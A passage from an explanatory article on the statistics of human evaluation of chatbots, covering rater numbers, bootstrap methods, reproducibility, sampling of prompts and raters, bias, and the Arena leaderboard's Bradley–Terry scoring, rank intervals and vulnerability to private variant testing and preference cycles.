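Single labels work for accuracy here because model B's errors come from random noise, which pulls its answers towards a coin toss and makes it disagree with people more often, even on single labels. Errors that are equally likely to go in either direction, as in the 70%/50% example, can cancel out. Pandita and colleagues did not try other kinds of noise, and they call this an important missing piece.

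In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) say that studies often need more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the team divides them well. The claim about ten raters is right for total variation, but for accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five sets of labels in *Forest vs Tree*. The claim about 1,000 labels depends on some very small samples of items, since 1,000 labels with 120 raters per comment cover only eight comments. Eight comments are enough in the simulator because B has the same kind of fault on every comment. A real model might misjudge only sarcastic comments, and a sample of eight could easily include none.

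The smallest budgets on real data, 250 labels, came from questions about job-related tweets. The parameters Pandita and colleagues fitted to these labels imply that less than 0.1% of the variance lies between tweets. Tweets simulated with these parameters are practically interchangeable, so one or two are enough. Real tweets are unlikely to be so alike, so the 250-label figure is a poor guide for planning.

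The best number of raters also depends on what the team wants to report. With 1,000 labels on the toxicity data and total variation as the metric, 120 raters per comment gave the lowest p-value, but five gave the narrowest confidence interval.

### When the same raters label many items

Both simulators draw every label independently, as if no person ever labelled two items. Homan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Assuming independence removes the rater term from the variance, which can be the largest source of error.

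To measure how raters differ, researchers need data that record who gave each label. One of the few suitable datasets is DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), which Aroyo and co-workers published in 2023. All 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, giving 43,050 rater-conversation pairs. In most datasets, a rater who rejects a lot may have received worse responses. This can't happen in DICES, so differences between raters' overall rejection rates come from the raters.

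*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tests a multi-level bootstrap on DICES and two other datasets. An ordinary bootstrap redraws only items. For DICES, the multi-level version redraws both conversations and raters, then uses the labels the drawn raters gave the drawn conversations. A harsh rater drawn twice counts twice on every conversation, so the spread of the results reflects differences between raters. The comparison method redraws raters separately for each conversation, which treats each conversation as if it had a new set of raters.

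The toxicity data needed a different version of the bootstrap, because the same raters labelled all 20 comments in a batch. This version resamples batches, then comments and raters within each batch. When 30% of model B's labels were random, accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed to detect a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. With 20% random labels, it rose from 1,000 to 5,000.

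The fivefold increase is approximate because the paper tested only certain budgets. The next lower ones were 250 and 1,000, so the true increase at 30% could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. On DICES, 5,000 labels were enough for accuracy with or without shared raters, though sharing raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045. For the smaller difference, 25,000 labels were enough if raters were new each time, but no budget up to 50,000 was enough once the bootstrap accounted for shared raters.

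The method can't make up for having too few raters. With three raters, one redraw in nine picks the same person three times, and the rater part of the standard error is about 18% too small on average.

### Why the recommended budgets differ

The three simulation papers recommend anything from a few hundred labels to tens of thousands. The range is wide even when they use the same toxicity data:

| Source | Metric | Fault in model B | Shared raters? | Labels | Best raters per comment |
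|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homan and colleagues | mean absolute error | shifts up to 0.2 | no | 500 | 50 |
| Homan and colleagues | mean absolute error | shifts up to 0.05 | no | 10,000 | 100 |
| *Forest vs Tree* | total variation | 30% noise | no | 1,000 | 120 |
| *Forest vs Tree* | accuracy | 30% noise | no | 2,500 | 1 |
| *Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* | accuracy | 30% random labels | no | 500 | 1 |
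| *Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* | accuracy | 30% random labels | yes | 2,500 | 1 |

The size of the difference to be detected has the largest effect on the number of labels needed. Halving the difference multiplies that number by four or five, much as in the sample-size formulas for comparing two proportions. The metric mainly determines how many raters each item needs, and shared raters raise the total number of labels. The total also depends on the details of the simulation. For accuracy with a 30% fault and no shared raters, one paper's simulation required 2,500 labels and the other's required 500.

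All three papers compare a perfect copy of the human raters with a damaged copy. In practice, both models are imperfect, and a developer usually wants to detect a much smaller difference than 30% random labels would produce. The larger budgets are therefore probably more realistic for close comparisons.

None of these budgets applies directly to the running example, which is about how often people accept the chatbot's own writing. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their simulator to such studies by modelling the ratings that each system's output receives. To estimate the failure rate, the team should give each response to one rater, use many raters, and record which rater labelled each response. A second label on perhaps 100 responses would also show how much the raters disagree.

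### Repeating published evaluations

Simulations predict how stable a result should be. Researchers in natural language processing have also tested this directly by repeating published human evaluations with new raters. Much of this work comes from ReproHum, a project in which many laboratories repeat evaluations from a chosen set of papers, and ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks on reproduction.

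The first obstacle was finding repeatable studies. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report that only 13% of the papers they examined had low enough barriers and enough available information to attempt a repeat. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they had selected, so they decided to standardize each experiment before having two laboratories repeat it. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 5% of human evaluations were repeatable without significant barriers, and about 20% with the original authors' help.

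There is no reliable figure for how often the results held. Belz (2025) reports in *QRA++* that the reproduction studies together indicate "worryingly low levels of reproducibility", but also that each team used its own criteria for success, often without stating them. Two repeats of the same experiment can also give very different results. Belz proposes measuring the degree of reproducibility, with separate measures for single scores, sets of scores, labels and findings. The measure for findings is the share of pairwise differences between systems that have the same direction in both studies. In three sets of experiments, results were more reproducible when the repeat was more like the original, but the type of system and the evaluation method also mattered.

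For single scores, Belz uses a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, with corrections for small samples. It needs careful interpretation when failures are rare, because it depends heavily on whether the team reports the acceptable rate or the failure rate. If the acceptable rate in the running example fell from 92% to 88% in a repeat study, the coefficient would be about 4%. For the corresponding failure rates of 8% and 12%, it would be about 40%.

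A repeat study can also produce a different score from the original even if neither contains a mistake. If each study uses three new raters to label 400 new responses, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so a drop from 92% to 88% would be unremarkable. With a new rater for every response, the standard error is about 1.9 points, and the same drop would be just large enough to suggest that something had changed.

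## Which prompts and which raters the result speaks for

A repeat study can also differ from the original because it samples different kinds of prompts or raters. A confidence interval describes only the population the study sampled. If the team in the running example took its 400 prompts from English conversations and its raters from one crowdsourcing site, its interval of 89.3% to 94.7% describes only how people on that site judge responses to English prompts. The team would need separate evidence to conclude that other users would judge other responses similarly.

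### Where the prompts come from

Survey statisticians call the list from which a study draws its sample the sampling frame. Prompts come from four main sources, and only one of them has a frame that resembles real use. Suppose that 32 of 400 responses fail in each case:

| Source of prompts | Claim that 32 failures in 400 support |
|---|---|
| Random sample of real traffic | About 8% of responses failed in the traffic and period sampled |
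| Fixed benchmark | The chatbot fails on 8% of these items, which is comparable with other models' results on them |
| Prompts the team wrote | The chatbot fails on 8% of the situations the team thought of |
| Red-team prompts, written to make the chatbot fail | These 32 failures are possible, and attackers of this skill found them in 400 attempts |

Even a random sample of traffic can exclude some users and conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, excluding temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. A model could often misread attached contracts without affecting their results.

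Their study is a rare direct comparison of random prompts and deliberately hard ones. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. From these responses they forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release, and they later checked the forecasts against real traffic. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, were correct in 7 of 13, which is about chance.

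Thirteen cases is a small sample. For GPT-5.4, when a rate had changed by less than that amount, assuming no change usually gave a better forecast. A GPT-5 model also assigned all the labels, both before and after release. The study therefore shows that random traffic predicts how this grader will label later traffic, but human raters might label it differently.

Hard prompts are still useful because they produce enough failures to study. In its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations about severe mental health symptoms. An automated grader found 92% of its responses compliant, compared with 27% for the previous version, so the failure rate fell by 89%. The estimated fall in real traffic was 65%. For emotional reliance, the failure rate fell by 94% on hard prompts and by an estimated 80% or so in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm, it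 fell by 61% on hard prompts and by an estimated 65% in real traffic. Results on the hard prompts matched the direction of the change in traffic each time, but did not reliably predict its size. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

### Sampling sensitive prompts on purpose

Consider a different chatbot. Routine prompts make up 99% of its traffic and have a failure rate of 2%. The other 1% are sensitive prompts, with a failure rate of 20%. The overall failure rate is

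$$0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.0218,$$

or 2.2%. A random sample of 400 prompts will contain about four sensitive ones. In 45% of such samples, none of the responses to sensitive prompts will fail, and the team will have no sign that these prompts are ten times as risky as the rest.

Stratified sampling solves this problem. The team divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. If it draws 200 routine and 200 sensitive prompts, it should see about 4 failures in the first group and 40 in the second. That is 44 failures in 400, or 11%, which is five times the true rate. To estimate the overall rate, the team has to weight each stratum's failure rate $\hat p_h$ by the stratum's share of traffic $W_h$:

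$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}.$$

This brings the estimate back to 2.2%. The split between the strata determines what the study measures well:

| Routine + sensitive prompts | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, sensitive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample (about 396 + 4) | 0.73 points | 20 points |
| 389 + 11 | 0.71 points | 12 points |
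| 300 + 100 | 0.80 points | 4.0 points |
| 200 + 200 | 0.98 points | 2.8 points |

The split of 389 and 11 gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate, but it hardly improves on a random sample. The main reason to oversample sensitive prompts is to learn how often the chatbot fails on them. A split of 300 and 100 does that while making the overall estimate only slightly less precise.

Finding enough sensitive prompts can be a lot of work. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a team would have to screen about 400,000 messages to find 200. In practice a classifier does the screening, and it misclassifies some prompts. These errors don't bias the overall estimate as long as the team defines the strata by the classifier's labels and knows what share of all traffic falls in each, because a sensitive prompt that the classifier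 misses can still be sampled from the "routine" stratum. However, the 20% then describes prompts that the classifier flags, which may differ from prompts that a clinician would call sensitive.

The same correction works when every prompt has its own chance $\pi_i$ of entering the sample. If $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the Hájek estimator is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}.$$

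In the 200/200 split, this counts each routine prompt 99 times as heavily as each sensitive one. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of language models for code, uses the estimator because it is more stable when the selection chances are very unequal. Importance sampling, which helps find rare failures, uses the same idea. But nobody knows the chance that a red-teamer would think of a particular prompt, so no weighting can turn a red team's success rate into a failure rate for ordinary users.

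### Whose judgement the raters represent

Raters come from a sampling frame too. Crowd panels are made up of people who signed up with a company to do paid tasks online. Volunteers, such as voters on public leaderboards, select themselves. Experts are the natural choice for a claim about professional standards, but they are seldom a random sample of their profession. OpenAI drew its clinicians from its own network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. The network is broad, but clinicians who agree to work with an AI company may see chatbots differently from those who don't.

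Researchers have two common ways to make a panel more like the population. They can set quotas, which fix the number of raters from each group in advance, or use post-stratification, which weights the labels afterwards so that each group counts according to its share of the population.

Suppose a different person judged each response in the running example, and only 40 of the 400 raters were 55 or older, although this age group makes up 30% of the chatbot's users. The 360 younger raters rejected 25 responses (6.9%) and the 40 older ones rejected 7 (17.5%), which gives the usual 32 rejections. Weighting by age changes the failure rate from 8% to

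$$0.70 \times 6.9\% + 0.30 \times 17.5\% = 10.1\%.$$

The estimate no longer meets the 10% threshold. Its standard error has also risen from 1.4 to 2.0 points, because 40 people now account for 30% of the weight.

Both quotas and weights assume that the raters in each group resemble the people in that group who did not take part. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) therefore recommends starting with social science research on which characteristics affect both people's willingness to label and the labels they give. Researchers can then ask raters about those characteristics, find the matching population figures, and calculate weights. The paper applied this to training data by duplicating some raters' labels, which improved the calibration of models that detect offensive language. The benefit was harder to assess for hate speech, which was rarer. The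 steps before duplication apply equally to evaluation.

### How much the choice of raters matters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, an early dataset built to study this. The participants included British and American samples matched to census data. In late 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on topics of their choice. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the responses on a sliding scale.

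The order of the models depended on who was rating and what the conversation was about. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those without a set theme, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of these shifts are probably noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 participants were too small to separate the top ten models reliably. Because participants chose their own topics, the regional shifts could also reflect differences in what people asked about, not just in what they liked.

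Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the US data, panels of 100 white participants seemed to do better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but their choices were worse for non-white participants, a loss that the population-wide average did not show. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model, shown beside three random others, would be a participant's favourite only 45% of the time.

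The HUMAINE study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), had far more participants. In it, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models, two at a time, in conversations of at least three turns. The three researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. They recruited similar numbers from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and weighted the results to census data. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28.

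Model rankings varied more with raters' age than with their politics or ethnicity. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the same age groups in Britain, it ranked second and tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a model could move several places without much change in its score. But the groups were of similar size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why the differences were about twice as large for age.

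HUMAINE's weighting adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. The model would therefore miss any preferences among older Republicans that neither their age nor their politics would predict.

The participants' choice of topics also limited what they could judge. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which model was better overall. They suggest that ordinary conversations seldom bring out differences in trust, ethics and safety. Participants can't assess how a chatbot handles a crisis if nobody brings one up, even if the panel is perfectly representative.

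For Meta's Community Alignment project, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, first surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses. One was the default response from a Llama model, and the other three expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Americans chose the default response 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. An evaluation that asked only Americans would have reported a clear majority for a response that Indians usually passed over. (Translation may account for part of the gap, because the responses were written in English and half of the Indian participants read them in Hindi.)

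Zhang and colleagues then collected the dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same countries. They set targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education, and describe how they missed them. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Annotators had to know basic English, which may have kept out people with less education. Those over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The older annotators who finished were probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age, and giving their answers extra weight would not correct for that difference.

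After a second round of recruitment, Zhang and colleagues selected 2,215 of the annotators to form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They gave up on balancing education, and they warn against treating the subsets as fully representative. Even a large company with a generous budget had this much trouble, so small teams should probably describe their raters in detail and make narrower claims.

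### Why more data does not remove bias

Suppose the team's way of finding prompts and raters gives 92% on average, but the true acceptance rate among the chatbot's users is 89%. Each interval is then centred about three points too high, and collecting more data makes the interval less likely to contain the truth:

| Prompts | Margin of error | Chance that the "95%" interval contains the true rate |
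|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 points | 80% |
| 400 | 2.7 points | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 6% |
| 4,000 | 0.8 points | less than one in a million |

Going from 400 to 4,000 prompts lowers the typical total error only from 3.3 points to 3.0. A random sample of about 107 prompts would be as accurate as the 4,000 biased ones, and a random sample of 110 would be more accurate than a biased sample of any size.

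Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this kind of error:

$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $f$ is the share of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly being in the sample goes with having a high value. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ close to zero, typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a population of $N$. Other ways of collecting data have no such safeguard.

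Using a survey of the 2016 US election, Meng estimated that the correlation $\rho$ was about −0.005 for Donald Trump's support, because his supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. For a candidate with half the vote, the error is 2.5 percentage points. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than 0.1 points, so the interval would almost certainly miss the candidate's true share.

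A large sample does help when it covers much of the population. With the same correlation, the formula gives an error of 0.25 points if the sample covers half the population, and 0.025 points if it covers 99%. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post on Meng's result, cautions against applying the intuition about a 99% sample to data that are merely big. Human evaluations of chatbots cover far less. If a team labels 4,000 of the 30 million responses a service produces in a month, a correlation of about 0.001 is enough to create the three-point bias.

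A team can't estimate this correlation from its labels, because it has labels only for responses that entered the sample. A team with a large convenience sample can add a small random one, which Meng would weight far more heavily than its size suggests. It can also report how much bias would change its conclusion. In the running example, the exact one-sided test gave an upper limit of 10.6% on the failure rate, which would stay below a 12% threshold if the study understated the rate by less than 1.4 points.

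### Choosing a winner and reusing the test

Picking the best of many versions can inflate a score by almost as much as the three-point sampling bias above, even if every sample is random. Suppose the team tests twenty versions of the chatbot, each truly acceptable 92% of the time, on separate sets of 400 prompts. The best score averages about 94.5%. If all the versions answer the same prompts, an easy set raises all their scores together, so their scores differ less by chance. If half of the variance is shared, the best score averages about 93.8%. Petrova and colleagues cite undisclosed private testing as one source of distortion in public rankings.

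Reusing a test set causes a similar problem more slowly. Say the team keeps its 400 prompts private and uses them only to ask whether each new version beats a target. Each answer influences what the team builds next. After $k$ yes/no answers, the team could have ended up with any of $2^k$ different models, and a safe margin has to cover all of them. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every one gives

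$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40 + k\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

The margin is 6.8 points with no earlier answers and 11.5 points after ten. To bring it back to 6.8, the team would need about 1,150 prompts, which is about 75 extra prompts for each earlier answer. These figures are for the worst case, and a team that isn't trying to exploit the test will usually do better.

The calculation fails if developers read the failed responses and use them to change the model. They might train the next version on the 32 prompts that failed, and it might then pass all 400. If the training fixed only a quarter of the failures on other prompts, the true failure rate would be 6%, but the measured rate would be 0%.

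Building a test from one model's failures also biases comparisons against that model. If two versions each fail on 8% of prompts, but never on the same ones, then on a test made up of the old version's failures, the old version scores 0% and the new one 100%, although users would see both fail equally often. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it built new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models fell short. This selection may be one reason its hard tests showed larger improvements on those two subjects than real traffic did.

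### When users ask different things

A random sample of last month's traffic also becomes outdated. With a stratified sample, the team can update the weights without collecting new labels. If sensitive prompts grow from 1% to 3% of traffic in the stratified example, the estimated failure rate rises from 2.2% to 2.5%. This reweighting works only while failure rates within each stratum stay the same, so the team still needs some fresh labels to check that they do.

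The OpenAI forecasts give some idea of how much drift matters. Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error for GPT-5.4 and found that the change in users' conversations alone would have put forecasts off by at most a factor of about 2.5. The worst forecast was off by a factor of 21, mostly because the test environment didn't match the real one. Replaying old conversations therefore worked better than one might expect, given that users would have replied differently to a different chatbot. But all of these models were in the same series, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a large change in what models can do.

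WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Forecasts of misbehaviour in recent GPT-5 models based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the age of the data mattered most for newer uses. In six categories linked to agentic work, where a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind, and reweighting cannot add them.

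## Pairwise preferences and model rankings

Old prompts are less of a problem if users bring new ones every day. On Arena, a website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, see responses from two models, and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard ranks models using millions of these votes. The target quantity therefore changes from a failure rate to how often people prefer one model's responses to another's.

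### From votes to scores

Simply counting wins would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, avoids this by giving each model $i$ a score $R_i$ and assuming that

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

Scores are given in Elo points, the units used to rate chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. At those scores, the formula predicts exactly as many wins for each model as it had, so an expected win over a weak opponent adds little to a model's score.

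The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, so A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. This prediction assumes that people's preferences follow the formula, and real votes can violate that assumption.

Telling a win rate close to 50% from an even split takes many votes. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual sample-size calculation gives these numbers of independent votes in a direct contest between two models:

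| Win rate | Lead in points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 200 |
| 55% | 35 | 785 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 50.7% | 5 | 38,000 |

A similar calculation gives the margin of error for one model's score. If the model has $n$ votes against opponents of about equal strength whose scores are already well known, the 95% margin is about $681/\sqrt{n}$ points.

### Arena at the end of 2026

Anyone can vote on Arena as often as they like, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A vote counts only if the user casts it before the site reveals the models' names. These volunteers choose their own prompts.

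The mix of prompts changed during 2026. Some people use the site to chat with one model of their choice, and in March Arena began turning 10% of those sessions into contests between two random models. It has counted the votes from these contests since 12 May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that they involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. Voters also showed two new biases, favouring the response on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula, similar to its adjustments for the style of a response. Even if these corrections work well, a score from June is based on a different population of prompts from a score in February.

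On 18 November, Arena's text leaderboard covered 422 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points, and the tenth-place model had 1,498. Under the formula, that 28-point gap means the leader would win about 54% of contests between the two.

Arena, then called LMArena, replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula for computing its intervals when it published its current ranking software. In Arena's table of intervals, a Google model with 4,273 votes has a margin of 10 points, another with 20,779 has 5, and an Anthropic model with 84,375 has 3. The rough formula above gives 10.4, 4.7 and 2.3. The close match suggests that Arena's intervals treat votes as independent, even though one person can cast many. If each voter cast ten votes with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the correct margins would be about 20% wider.

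The scores also depend on how Arena handles ties. Its older method counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls scores closer together. When Arena leaves ties out, the top score rises from 1,526 to 1,550, and the gap between first and sixth place grows from 23 points to 28.

### Intervals for ranks

An interval for a model's score doesn't directly give an interval for its rank. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of other models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits exceed the model's lower limit. The Anthropic model with 84,375 votes is ranked sixth, but its spread runs from third to eleventh.

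These spreads come from separate 95% intervals, so they don't guarantee that the whole ranking is right. Even if every interval has the correct coverage, on average about 21 of the 422 will miss the true score. Many of these misses won't affect a rank, because Arena separates two models only when their intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than an ordinary test of the difference. But Arena doesn't state an error rate for all the spreads together.

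Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, offer such a guarantee. They define a model's quality as the probability that people prefer its response to that of another model chosen at random from the list. Each model gets a rank-set, a range of possible positions. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, all the rank-sets together contain the true ranking. The guarantee holds in the limit of many human comparisons, and it doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. (The method can also add a large number of comparisons by a model judge to a small number by people.)

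To build the rank-sets, Chatzi and colleagues first compute a joint confidence region, an ellipsoid that contains the true qualities of all $k$ models with 95% probability. They separate two models only if one is better than the other everywhere in that region. This requires

$$|\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j| > \sqrt{\chi^2_{k,0.95}}\;\times\;\text{SE}(\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j),$$

where $\chi^2_{k,0.95}$ is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. (One version of the paper divides by this term instead of multiplying, which would make the rank-sets far too narrow.) With ten models, a difference has to exceed 4.3 standard errors. With Arena's 422, it would have to exceed about 22. A Bonferroni correction over all the pairs would need only about 3.3 and 5, so the ellipsoid is an expensive way to get a joint guarantee on a long list.

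The true ranking in this guarantee also depends on which models are on the list. If a developer adds five models that do badly against A, A's quality rises and it may overtake B, even though annotators' preferences haven't changed.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Intervals allow for chance in the sampling of votes, but they don't show how much a ranking depends on particular votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the result. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential ones, and recomputed the ranking to confirm that it changed. This method can miss other small sets that would also change the ranking.

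In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote's effect on a score is proportional to the gap between the result and the prediction. A loss with a predicted probability of 5% has almost twice the effect of a loss to an equally rated model.

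This fragility is less serious than it sounds, because models are practically tied if two votes can reverse the lead, and the confidence intervals should show that. Close contests are also fragile outside AI. Huang and colleagues could change the top team in a record of 109,892 NBA games by removing 17 of them.

More worryingly, they found that in some arenas where the interval-based ranking had a single leader, removing a small share of votes ended its sole lead. This can happen even in a very large dataset. If two models meet $n$ times and one is only just significantly ahead, its lead is about $1.96\sqrt n$ votes, which is 196 votes out of 10,000 (2%) or 1,960 out of a million (0.2%). As the dataset grows, a smaller share of careless or dishonest votes can therefore reverse such a lead. Huang and colleagues cite work in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, changed the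 top of the ranking. In September 2025, Arena began to filter out users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

The most robust human ranking they tested was MT-bench, where changing the leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. They think this is probably because of its expert raters and 80 carefully written questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also has only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

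### Private tests and uneven sampling

A developer can also influence its score by choosing which model to submit. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million Arena contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its release of Llama 4. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a developer could try many variants and release the best. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.)

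As an experiment, researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the difference is ordinary noise, as Arena pointed out in its reply. But a developer that can publish only the higher score benefits from this noise.

The two sides disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose scores varied around 1,200, and reported gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 or 20 of them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical reply, objects that the simulation mixes chance with real differences in quality, and that its result depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Using real Arena data, the operators estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. A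 rough calculation supports their estimate. A score from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. By the same calculation, 27 variants with 1,000 votes each would give a gain of about 22 points.

Even an 11-point difference separates third place from fifth on the current leaderboard. Arena argues that new votes after the release remove the bias. They do remove the part due to luck, but a variant can also win because it suits Arena's voters and prompts particularly well, and new votes from the same people on the same kinds of prompts will preserve that advantage. The operators consider this legitimate, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is legitimate for claims about Arena's users, but a buyer with different users may benefit much less.

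In its first public response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the released model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the developer can use the scores to choose which model to release. Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test private variants and withdraw them. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release.

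Singh and colleagues also found very uneven sampling. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. With ten times as many votes, a model's interval is about a third as wide. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. According to its current policy, it reweights the votes so that sampling rates don't bias the scores. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula, uneven sampling would affect only the precision of the scores, so reweighting would be unnecessary.

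### When majorities go in a circle

Preferences don't have to follow the formula. Suppose Arena's voters consist of three equally large groups that rank three models differently:

| Group | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | A | B | C |
| Students | B | C | A |
| Novelists | C | A | B |

Majority preferences among three models can form a loop, which political theorists call a Condorcet cycle. This happens if programmers, students and novelists each make up a third of the voters, and programmers and novelists prefer A to B, programmers and students prefer B to C, and students and novelists prefer C to A. Whichever model the leaderboard ranks first, some other model beats it with two thirds of the votes.

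If model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, and every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. More votes narrow the intervals around these scores, but the predictions are still wrong. If A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs, A scores 51 points above C and 102 above B, although it still loses to C two thirds of the time. Arena's reweighting could restore the tie, but the scores still wouldn't show the cycle.

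The frequency of such cycles depends on how people's preferences vary. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers every possible mixture of the six ways to rank three responses, and finds that about 6% of the mixtures produce a cycle. Under its model of random preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real preferences are less random, and averaging over many prompts may remove some cycles between models. A team can check for cycles by comparing each pair's win rate with the formula's prediction.

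### Strength of preference

Votes can also form a perfectly consistent ranking and still put the wrong model first. Say that 60% of users slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, and that we can measure each model's benefit to a user on a scale from 0 to 1:

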